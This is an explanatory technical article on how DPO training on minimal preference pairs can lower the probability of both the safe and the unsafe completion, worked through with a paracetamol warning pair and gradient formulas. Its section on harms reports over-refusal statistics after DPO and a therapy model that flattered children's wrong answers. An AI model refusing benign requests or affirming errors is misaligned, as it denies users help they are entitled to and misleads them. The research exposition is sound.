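# Minimal-pair preference data in safety training and the suppression of both completions

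## Preference pairs in safety training and how both completions can lose probability

A preference pair is a training example for a language model that consists of one prompt and two responses, one of which a human rater or another model has marked as better. The better response is called the chosen completion and the worse one the rejected completion. In safety data, the chosen completion is usually the safe one and the rejected completion the unsafe one. Developers use these pairs in safety training to teach a model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive requests that deserve an answer. Preference datasets can be large; the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers built more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety.

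The two completions in a minimal pair differ only in a word, a phrase or a sentence, so little besides the safety difference separates them. Training on the pair is meant to make the chosen completion more likely and the rejected one less likely, but in practice both can become less likely. The probability they lose goes to other responses to the prompt, including ones no rater has seen. Do minimal pairs cause this, and when is it harmful?

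Contrastive training can suppress the completion it should promote, but textual closeness alone does not decide whether it does. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by edit distance (roughly, how many changes turn one text into the other) and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. In nearly all the groups, chosen completions gained probability on average. A measure of similarity computed from the model's internal representations did predict the losses. UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers that different models wrote independently, so the test is weaker evidence about pairs that differ in one sentence. But in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared four datasets and got their best results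 from the one they had made by lightly revising the model's own answers, which is evidence against the idea that closeness itself is the fault. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats the suppression of chosen completions as a critical issue and connects it with similarity in the model's representations.

### From tokens to completions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole completion is the product of these:

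$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the completion, *y_k* its *k*-th token and *y_{<k}* the tokens before it. Multiplying token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gives a completion probability of 0.36. Sixty tokens at 0.9 each give only about 0.002. Because these products get so small, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible completions of a prompt add up to one, so any probability that the two completions in a pair lose in total goes to other completions.

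Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each successive token in example responses. Because these examples include no rejected completions, they give the model no direct signal about which similar responses are dangerous. Fine-tuning on a sound medical answer, for example, also raises the probability of the opening that a careless answer might share with it. Preference pairs provide the missing signal by including a rejected completion with each preferred one.

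### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences. They then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that for the best model under this arrangement, reward and probability are tied together. Divide a response's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm and multiply by β: the result is the response's reward, up to a term that depends on the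 prompt alone. They also assumed, following the Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Subtract one reward from the other and the prompt's term cancels, so no separate reward model is necessary. For a chosen completion *y⁺* and a rejected completion *y⁻* the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,[m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}]\right), \qquad m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

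where π_θ is the model in training, *m_θ* its margin on the pair, *m_ref* the same difference under the reference model π_ref, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of this over all pairs.

The margin is the log-probability of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one, and the bracket in the formula is the model's current margin minus the reference model's. The loss on a pair therefore depends only on how far the margin has moved from its starting value, and it falls as the margin grows. Subtracting the same amount from both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. The reference model contributes only a fixed offset to the margin in the DPO loss, so it does not keep the chosen completion's probability from falling, although the older procedure uses it to keep the language model from straying.

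Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a variant of the original problem in which the penalty covers only the responses that appear in the data. If some response outside the data earns at least as much reward as those in it, every optimal solution of this variant reduces both the chosen and the rejected completion to at most 1/e, about 37 per cent, of their reference probabilities. This shows that a fall in both completions is compatible with the objective that the loss encodes, but the result concerns ideal solutions and does not predict what a particular training run will do.

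Rafailov and colleagues describe the intuitive effect of a DPO update as raising the probability of the preferred completion and lowering that of the dispreferred one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the margin also grows when both probabilities rise and the preferred completion's rises more, or when both fall and the dispreferred completion's falls more. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of joint movement on a summarization dataset and attributes them to gradient entanglement, in which each completion's change in probability depends on the other's gradient. A joint rise is a safety problem of its own, because the unsafe completion becomes more likely while the loss falls.

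### A minimal pair about paracetamol

Suppose someone with a cold and a bad headache asks whether they can take paracetamol. The table gives two possible answers, with the one sentence that differs in italics.

| Chosen completion | Rejected completion |
|---|---|
| Yes, most adults can take paracetamol for a headache. Follow the instructions on the packet and keep count of the tablets you have taken. *Do not combine it with cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.* Rest and plenty to drink will also help. If you still need the tablets after three days, speak to a doctor. | Yes, most adults can take paracetamol for a headache. Follow the instructions on the packet and keep count of the tablets you have taken. *You can safely combine it with cold remedies that also contain paracetamol.* Rest and plenty to drink will also help. If you still need the tablets after three days, speak to a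 doctor. |

The warning is sound. The NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* advises against taking the drug with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies, because the combined dose may be too high. In the United States, where the drug is called acetaminophen, the FDA warns that too much can cause severe liver damage and that many products contain it. The question is harmless, so refusing to answer it would also be a mistake.

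The first two sentences are identical in both answers and follow the same prompt, so they contribute the same amount to each log-probability and cancel out of the margin. If training made the model less likely to begin with "Yes, most adults can take paracetamol", both completions would lose probability, but the DPO loss on this pair would not change as a result. The closing sentences also match word for word, but they follow different advice, so their probabilities can differ.

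### The arithmetic of a falling loss

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen completion a probability of 0.50, the rejected completion 0.40, and all other responses combined 0.10. Real paragraphs of this length would have much lower probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The middle column shows a possible result of training, and the last column shows a better one.

| | Before training | After training | A happier result |
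|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen completion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rejected completion | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All third responses | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

In the middle column, the log-probability of the chosen completion has changed by ln(0.20/0.50), or −0.92, and that of the rejected completion by ln(0.02/0.40), or −3.00. The margin has therefore grown by 2.08. Multiplying by β gives 0.208, and −log σ(0.208) is about 0.595. The loss has fallen from 0.693 even though the chosen completion has lost more than half its probability and the model now gives some third response 78 per cent of the time. The better result has exactly the same loss, because the chosen completion is ten times as likely as the rejected one in both columns, so a developer who watched only the loss could not tell the two results apart.

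Training would not stop there. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, a weighting factor scales each pair's update according to how well the model already separates the two completions. For this pair the factor has shrunk only from 0.50 to 0.45, so the next update would push to widen the margin almost as strongly as the first did.

Because the margin is measured in log probabilities, lowering the rejected completion's probability can also increase it far more than raising the chosen completion's can. If the chosen completion starts at a probability of 0.50, raising it can add at most ln 2, about 0.69, to the margin, because a probability cannot exceed one. Lowering the rejected completion's probability toward zero can add any amount. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make this asymmetry central to their criticism. They argue that the loss approaches its minimum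 as the rejected probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen completion retains. They also report that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data.

Real training runs can look much like the middle column. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of chosen completions fell by 11.90 and that of rejected completions by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 divides a completion's probability by almost 150,000, but spread evenly over a hundred tokens, it would lower the probability of each by only about 11 per cent. The result confirms that the loss permits a joint fall in practice, but because these were ordinary preference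 pairs rather than minimal ones, it doesn't show whether one-sentence differences make the fall worse.

### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

Razin and colleagues call this phenomenon likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs in a dataset when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen completions. It occurs for a single pair when the chosen completion loses log-probability. A dataset can therefore show no displacement on average even if many of its pairs do. The definition does not depend on how similar the completions are or on whether the change causes any harm.

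Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gained probability are as preferable as the chosen completion, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. The 0.78 in the worked example might consist of paraphrases such as "Check the label of your cold remedy first, since it may already contain paracetamol", which would be harmless. It might equally consist of new wordings of the careless advice, in which case training has made the model more dangerous even though the loss went down. Neither term covers a shift towards vague answers that are only somewhat worse than the chosen one.

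A drop in the chosen completion's probability can be harmless. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the likelihood of better completions with how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found that higher likelihood did not consistently bring better performance. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer one reason. The chosen completion is better than the rejected one, but it may be worse than what the model already writes. If it deserves eight out of ten and the model's own answers deserve nine, making it more likely may make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues were training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 80 per cent of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from weaker models.

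It is harder to argue that displacement is harmless in safety training. A developer who has written a correct warning wants the model to keep giving it, in the same words or others, and many of the alternatives are unacceptable. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, but they also found that training meant to teach refusal can make refusals rarer.

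### Three ways to do harm

The worst result is that the model complies with a harmful request. This can happen whether both completions in the pair are refusals or one is a refusal and the other a dangerous answer, if the probability they lose goes to a different dangerous answer. On a harmless prompt like the paracetamol question, the worst result is bad advice worded differently from either completion.

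In over-refusal, the opposite failure, the model refuses a request that is harmless or that it could answer safely. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusals of benign and harmful prompts separately, before and after DPO. A Llama model refused 22.0 per cent of benign prompts before DPO and 31.3 per cent after, although the benign pairs in the training data ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of benign prompts fell from 18.6 to 13.7 per cent, and refusals of harmful prompts fell from 92.4 to 89.5 per cent. The study did not track the probabilities of the completions, so displacement is only one possible explanation. Over-refusal can also have other causes. The *Index SLM Technical Report* attributes a rise in the refusal rate to human-written refusals, explaining that the model already assigned such text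 a low probability. Refusals generated by the model itself did not have this effect.

A model may also evade the question, ramble or repeat itself, without refusing or complying. A refusal rate does not distinguish these answers from compliance. When Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, 44 replies to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user safely elsewhere. Counting all 44 as compliance would have overstated the number of harmful replies and hidden the confused ones.

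Researchers have found degraded text after safety training on closely edited pairs. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies a dialogue model for therapy with autistic children, which tended to affirm a child's wrong answers. Lai and colleagues made preference pairs by asking a language model to change one reply as little as possible. With DPO on these pairs, the share of replies free of such flattery rose from 58 to 87 per cent on one base model. But the share of replies with thirty tokens or more also rose, from 2.2 to 10.4 per cent, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences rose from 1.0 to 4.1 per cent. Lai and colleagues found that the model had become less likely to stop where a reference reply stopped, and that DPO had disturbed the words shared by both completions more than their own token-weighted method did. The replies averaged only thirteen to seventeen characters,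 so even a small edit changed much of the text. The training pairs were only 37 per cent similar by edit distance, so they resemble the paracetamol pair more in purpose than in form.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, using pairs that were not minimally edited. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained a short learnable prefix on pairs of answers, one from a safer model and one from the original. DPO alone made the output safer but less fluent, and supervised fine-tuning before DPO restored the fluency.

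## How one training step lowers both completions

A language model uses the same parameters to set the probability of every completion, so a training step that makes an unsafe answer less likely also changes the probability of the safe one. When the two answers share most of their words, their probabilities tend to move in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues derived formulas for the size of these changes in a single DPO step. The formulas give an exact condition for both probabilities to fall, which depends only partly on how similar the completions are.

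### The changes in both log-probabilities

The gradient of a completion's log-probability is a list with one number for each parameter of the model. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Shifting the parameters along the gradient therefore makes the completion more likely, and shifting them the opposite way makes it less likely. Call the gradient of the chosen completion *g⁺* and that of the rejected completion *g⁻*. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss for a single pair changes the parameters θ by

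$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta m)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and Δ*m* is how much the margin has grown since training began. The step adds *C* times the chosen gradient and subtracts *C* times the rejected one. When training starts, Δ*m* is zero for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, so the logistic factor is one half and *C* equals ηβ/2. *C* is always positive, so it affects how far the probabilities move but not in which direction.

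To a first approximation, the effect of the step on a completion is the inner product of that completion's gradient with the parameter change: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared norm, the norm being a measure of the gradient's overall size. This leads to the two formulas of Yuan and colleagues:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

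$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

In the formula for the chosen completion, the squared norm of its own gradient raises its probability, and the inner product lowers it because the same step also lowers the rejected completion. In the formula for the rejected completion, the squared norm lowers its probability and the inner product raises it. This mutual dependence is called gradient entanglement. If the inner product were zero, the chosen completion would become more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the developer intended.

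The inner product is seldom zero. Dividing it by both norms gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on a summarization dataset, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. A training step has three possible outcomes, depending on how the inner product compares with the two squared norms.

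| Inner product of the gradients | Chosen completion | Rejected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than the chosen squared norm, smaller than the rejected one | Falls | Falls |
| Larger than the rejected squared norm, smaller than the chosen one | Rises | Rises |

The inner product cannot be larger than both squared norms, so the chosen completion never falls while the rejected one rises.

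Suppose the squared norm is 4 for the chosen gradient *g⁺* and 9 for the rejected gradient *g⁻*, and their inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability changes by *C*(4 − 5), or −*C*, and the rejected one by *C*(5 − 9), or −4*C*. Both completions become less likely, but the margin grows by 3*C*. If the two squared norms are swapped, the changes are +4*C* and +*C*, so both completions become more likely, including the unsafe one, and the margin again grows by 3*C*. In general, the margin grows by *C* times the squared norm of *g⁺* − *g⁻*, which is never negative. The loss therefore improves whether both completions become less likely, both become more likely, or only the chosen one does.

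These formulas ignore the curvature of the log-probability, so they are reliable only for small steps. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared first-order predictions like these with the actual effect of one training step, at checkpoints throughout DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The squared correlation was close to 1, but they measured the effect on responses the finished model had produced, not on the completions in the training pairs. Even with a high correlation, the predicted change can have the wrong sign when it is close to zero, as it often will be for a minimal pair.

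### Gradients of equal norm

If both gradients have the same norm *n*, their inner product is at most *n*² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The change in the chosen log-probability, *C*(*n*² − ⟨*g⁺*, *g⁻*⟩), therefore cannot be negative, and the change in the rejected log-probability cannot be positive. To first order, the step cannot lower both log-probabilities, however similar the two completions are.

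This is easy to miss, because similarity gets most of the blame for likelihood displacement. Similarity does its harm in combination with unequal norms. Dividing the formula for the chosen completion by the norms gives the full condition: the chosen completion falls exactly when

$$\cos(g^+, g^-) > \frac{\lVert g^+\rVert}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

In the worked example, the chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 2 and 3, and their cosine is 5/6, or 0.83. Both completions fall because the cosine exceeds the ratio of the norms, 2/3. The more closely the gradients align, the smaller the difference in norms needed to lower both completions. At a cosine of 0.8, the rejected gradient has to be more than 25 per cent larger than the chosen one, compared with about 11 per cent at 0.9 and only about 1 per cent at 0.99. The CHES score of Razin and colleagues has the same form as the first-order formula,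 an inner product minus a squared norm, but it uses the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the same equations for training in continuous time and extend them to losses that weight the two completions differently. They define a "disentanglement band", the range of ratios of chosen weight to rejected weight within which the chosen completion's probability does not fall and the rejected one's does not rise. DPO weights the two sides equally, so its ratio is always 1. The centre of the band is the norm of the rejected gradient divided by the norm of the chosen gradient, so DPO is at the centre when the norms are equal and moves toward an edge as they diverge. The band also narrows as the cosine between the gradients approaches 1. In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, DPO often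 lowered the probability of both completions, and they propose rescaling the gradients by their norms to prevent this.

Even with equal norms, the chosen completion gains little from a near-identical pair. If both squared norms are 10, a cosine of 0.5 gives it a gain of 5*C*, but a cosine of 0.99 gives it only 0.1*C*. Effects that the formula leaves out can easily outweigh so small a gain. Developers train on many pairs at once, and the steps for other pairs also change this pair's probabilities. Most also use an optimizer such as AdamW, which scales the update separately for each parameter and so changes the relevant inner products. Equal norms therefore rule out one cause of a joint fall, but other causes can still produce one.

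### What makes the rejected gradient larger

A completion's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a longer completion usually has a larger one. Less probable tokens also produce larger gradients. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to these logits has absolute values that sum to 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the token's probability. The sum is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 1.6 for one with a probability of 0.2.

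A few tokens can dominate a response's gradient. In measurements on Llama-3-Base 8B, *ConfPO* (2025) found that most tokens in both preferred and dispreferred responses had small gradient norms, while a few had very large ones. One unexpected word may therefore be enough to make the gradient norms of the two responses in a minimal pair unequal. A pair can also be close in wording but far apart in probability, or the reverse. For this reason, *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of the quality of preference pairs, treats edit distance and the gap between the two log-probabilities under the reference model as separate kinds of distance.

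Many safety pairs probably have the harmful combination. A model already trained on good answers will tend to assign a lower probability to careless advice than to a sound warning, so the rejected completion will have the larger gradient. The opposite can happen with a request that the model tends to comply with. The refusal is then less probable and has the larger gradient, and if the overlap is great enough, the probability of the unsafe answer rises along with that of the refusal. Both are inferences from the formula, since none of these studies compared gradient norms on safety pairs that differ by one sentence.

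Training may also create the imbalance. Suppose the gradient norms start out equal and the first step raises the probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The rejected completion's tokens now tend to have larger gradients, while the chosen completion's gradients have shrunk. A later step can then lower the probability of both completions, even though the first could not.

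One common way to build a pair leads straight to unequal norms. Suppose a developer makes the rejected completion by adding a harmful sentence to the end of the chosen one. Leaving aside the token that marks the end of the text, the rejected gradient is *g⁺* + *e*, where *e* is the gradient of the extra sentence. The change in the chosen log-probability is then

$$C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^+ + e\rangle\right) = -C\,\langle g^+, e\rangle$$

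The update no longer directly raises the probability of the chosen completion's text. That probability falls whenever the gradient of the harmful sentence overlaps positively with the gradient of the answer before it, which is plausible when both are on the same subject and in the same style. The end marker would offset some of this drop, because training also makes the model more likely to stop where the chosen completion stops.

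### A pair that differs in one word

A single inner product for the whole completion does not show what happens to individual words, so Yuan and colleagues analysed two completions of equal length that differ at only one position. In the simplest version of their model, training adjusts the logits at each position directly, without a network. The changes differ considerably before, at and after the differing word. The figures below are multiples of *C*.

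The step changes nothing before the differing word, because the shared opening cancels out of the margin, as in the paracetamol pair, and so its gradients cancel too. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, show that this cancellation is also exact in a real network. They train models to write structured records, such as lists of the entities and relations in a scientific abstract, from pairs of records that often differ in only a few tokens. In practice, they note, if the model is unsure of the shared opening, DPO provides no direct signal to correct it.

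At the differing word, training works as intended. If the chosen word has probability *p* and the rejected word has probability *q*, the chosen word's log-probability rises by 1 − *p* + *q* and the rejected word's falls by 1 + *p* − *q*. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the rise is 0.7 and the fall is 1.3. The main text of the paper by Yuan and colleagues reverses the signs of *p* and *q* in the formula for the rise, which would make it 1.3, but the derivation in their appendix is correct. When the chosen word's probability is already close to 1, its log-probability can barely rise, and 1 − *p* + *q* is close to 0, whereas the reversed formula would give a value close to 2.

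After the differing word, the shared text becomes less likely. Let *p_i*(*v*) be the probability of token *v* at position *i* following the chosen word, and *q_i*(*v*) its probability at the same position following the rejected word. For the token *v\** that both completions contain at that position, the log-probability in the chosen completion changes by

$$(1-p_i(v^*))\,(q_i(v^*)-p_i(v^*)) \;-\; \sum_{v \neq v^*} p_i(v)\,(q_i(v)-p_i(v))$$

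Suppose only two tokens are possible at this position. The shared token has probability 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected word, so the other token has probability 0.1 and 0.2. The first term is 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, and the second subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the total change for the shared token is −0.02.

A word that appears in both completions can lose probability in both, even though training raises it in one and lowers it in the other. The reason is again the size of the gradients. The shared token is less certain after the rejected word, so its gradient there is twice as large, and the two gradients point in the same direction. Their squared norms are 0.02 and 0.08, and their inner product is 0.04. By the general formulas, the token changes by −0.02 in the chosen completion and −0.04 in the rejected one. The downward push is larger than the upward one at each such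 position, and the small losses add up.

| Shared tokens after the differing word | Chosen completion | Rejected completion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| 10 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| 35 | 0 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| 70 | −0.7 | −4.1 | +3.4 |

When the completions share 35 tokens after the differing word, the losses on those tokens cancel the gain at that word. With more shared tokens, the chosen completion becomes less likely. But the margin between the completions grows faster as the shared ending gets longer, so a developer watching the margin would think training worked best on the longest pair.

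This result depends on Yuan and colleagues' assumptions that each shared token is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one, and that every other token is no more likely after the chosen word. If the shared ending fits the rejected word better, the example reverses, and the token gains 0.04 in the chosen completion and 0.02 in the rejected one. It may therefore matter which version of a text came first, because the rest of the text was written to follow that version's word. The assumptions are likely to hold when a developer changes one word of a sound answer to create the rejected completion, but may fail when the developer repairs a dangerous answer to create the chosen one.

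The derivation also subtracts the two gradients position by position, as though the logits after the chosen word and the logits after the rejected word were the same parameters. A real network shares its parameters between similar contexts, but an update in one context carries over only partly to another. If none of the downward push carried over, the token in the example would gain 0.02 in the chosen completion. If half of it did, the token would not change. The shared ending loses probability only when more than half carries over. The toy model assumes that all of it does, so it shows the effect at full strength.

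### A sentence in place of a word

The two versions of the paracetamol answer differ in one sentence, which opens with "Do not" in one and "You can safely" in the other. The text from "combine it with cold remedies" to the end of the answer is the same in both. This shared ending is thirty words long, including nine from the differing sentence. If each token in it lost 0.02, the total loss would nearly cancel a gain of 0.7. What follows extends the one-word analysis to whole sentences by inference, and no experiment has tested this extension on safety data.

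The loss per token would vary a great deal. When only two tokens are possible, it is 2(1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the shared token's probabilities after the chosen and the rejected wording. "Rest and plenty to drink will also help" is about equally natural after either piece of advice. If a token in it has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, it loses only 0.002, and 350 such tokens would cancel the gain at the differing word. But if both answers went on to say "Taking both could damage your liver", that sentence would fit the warning and clash with the careless advice. A token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 loses 0.4, so two of them would outweigh the gain. The text most at risk is therefore an explanation that makes sense only with the safe answer, if the editor also leaves it in the unsafe one.

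When the differing sentence comes first, this effect can reach the whole rest of the answer. An opening sentence usually influences nearby wording more than later wording, so probabilities should fall most just after it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token and found much larger differences near the start of a response than later on. However, ordinary preference pairs usually differ from the beginning, so this pattern may reflect where the pairs differ as much as how the effects spread.

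When the completions differ in the middle, less text follows the difference and can lose probability, but the completions also share an opening. The opening's gradients cancel out of the step, but in a real network the step can still change the opening's probability because it alters parameters the opening also depends on. The same can happen when the completions differ only at the very end, where the one-word analysis predicts no harm.

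Yuan and colleagues examine that last arrangement in a slightly more realistic model, whose final layer is shared by all positions while its internal representations stay fixed. They assume that the model is evenly divided among a number of tokens at the last position, including the chosen and the rejected one. Let *h* be the internal representation at that position, and let *k* be the inner product of the shared opening's gradient with the difference between the gradients of the two final tokens. Their equations reduce to

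$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,(\lVert h\rVert^2 + k), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,(-\lVert h\rVert^2 + k)$$

The final token always contributes ‖*h*‖² in the intended direction. The shared opening contributes the same amount, *k*, to both completions. If *k* is below −‖*h*‖², both completions fall, and if it is above ‖*h*‖², both rise. A longer opening adds more terms to *k*, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that a long opening makes such joint movement more likely. In the paracetamol example, a step that teaches the model to begin its last sentence with "Do not" might also make it more likely to begin earlier sentences that way, and so less likely to produce the words that are there now. Moving the difference to the end therefore removes one source of loss, but the shared opening can still lose probability.

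Much of the problem comes from text that both completions contain, so leaving some of that text out of the loss may help. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that excluding the most frequent tokens reduces the alignment of the two gradients. Lai and colleagues also blame a loss that treats all tokens as equally important for the damage to shared text in their therapy replies.

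### Experiments on nearly identical answers

Yuan and colleagues tested the position-by-position analysis with GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI language model, which had to label the sentiment of statements such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo." After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with DPO on answers in different formats. The single-token format paired "positive" with "negative". In the short-suffix format, the chosen answer was "It has a positive sentiment", and the rejected answer replaced "positive" with "negative". The long-suffix format added "based on my judgement" to both answers. In both suffix formats, the chosen and rejected answers share text before and after the differing word.

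The chosen answer gained probability only in the single-token format. It lost probability with the short suffix and lost more with the long one. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers quickly fell below zero for single tokens and stayed there. It was positive for the longer answers and highest with the long suffix. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients word by word in one long-suffix pair. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical words were much more alike, with a similarity close to 1 in some cases.

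These are true minimal pairs, and the result is in the direction the analysis predicts, but differences in answer length complicate the comparison. A longer answer has more tokens, so its total log probability can fall further even if each token loses the same amount. No format placed the differing word at the end of a longer answer, so the results can't separate the effect of a shared opening from that of a shared ending.

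Yuan and colleagues present the suffix results as agreeing with their gradient condition, but the cosines they plot lie only between roughly −0.2 and 0.4. Even at 0.4, both completions would lose probability only if the rejected gradient were more than two and a half times as large as the chosen one, which is hard to imagine for two sentences that differ only in "positive" and "negative". The inner product was therefore probably smaller than the chosen gradient's squared norm. In that case, the formula for a single pair predicts that the chosen completion should have gained probability, but it lost probability.

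Something outside the single-pair formula probably contributed, possibly the effect of other training examples. The chosen answer to a cheerful statement is the rejected answer to a gloomy one, and GPT-2 was trained on both kinds, so a step on one pair could easily lower the chosen answer in another. Averages may also hide individual pairs or moments at which the condition failed. The experiment is good evidence that shared text around a differing word goes with a loss of probability for the chosen answer, but weaker evidence that the inner-product condition explains the loss.

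Fodeh and colleagues provide a larger test on closely matched pairs, although they measured accuracy, not probability. They built rejected records by slightly changing correct ones, for instance by swapping a label for one that the model often confused with it. Only about 20 per cent of the tokens in one dataset, and 13 per cent in the other, directly determined whether a record was correct. They applied standard DPO to six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On the main labels in a dataset of clinical communication, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell for four models and rose for two. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points for the smallest model to a gain of 3.4 for one with 14 billion parameters.

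## Which responses gain the lost probability

When both completions in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, and there are two main accounts of which ones. Razin and colleagues start from the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so in their account the gains depend on how the chosen and rejected completions differ. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, and conclude that the gains go mainly to the output that was already most likely.

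### Subtracting one similar token from another

At each position, the network condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding. If the chosen and rejected completions are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in a similar direction. Razin and colleagues proved that the log-probability of a third token *z* changes at a rate proportional to

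$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c$$

where *W* stands for a token's vector and *c* is the same for every third token. The better a token's vector aligns with the difference, the faster its log-probability grows. This is proportional growth, so a token that starts at one in a million can become a hundred times as likely and still almost never appear.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share. "No" and "Never" are both negative answers, so their difference may contain little of that negative meaning, or even point away from it. Suppose token vectors had only two coordinates, the first for how negative an answer is and the second for how casual. If "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, −1), then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), which points toward less negative and more casual answers.

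| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Inner product with (−1, 2) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0.85 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | 0.05 | −5 | −5.15 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | 4 | +3.85 |

The probability-weighted average of the three inner products is 0.15. The last column subtracts this average from each token's inner product and gives the result in multiples of the step size. The chosen token, "No", loses a little probability, while "Yes" gains some even though it does not appear in the pair. These figures include only the effect of moving the hidden embedding. The step also changes the token vectors, which favours "No", so in a real model either effect could be larger.

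If "No" were preferred to "Yes" instead, the difference between their vectors would be (4, 0), which is purely negative in meaning. "No" would then gain 1.4, and "Never", which means much the same thing, would gain 5.4. Pairs with opposite meanings therefore tend to shift probability to synonyms of the chosen token, while pairs with similar meanings can shift it almost anywhere.

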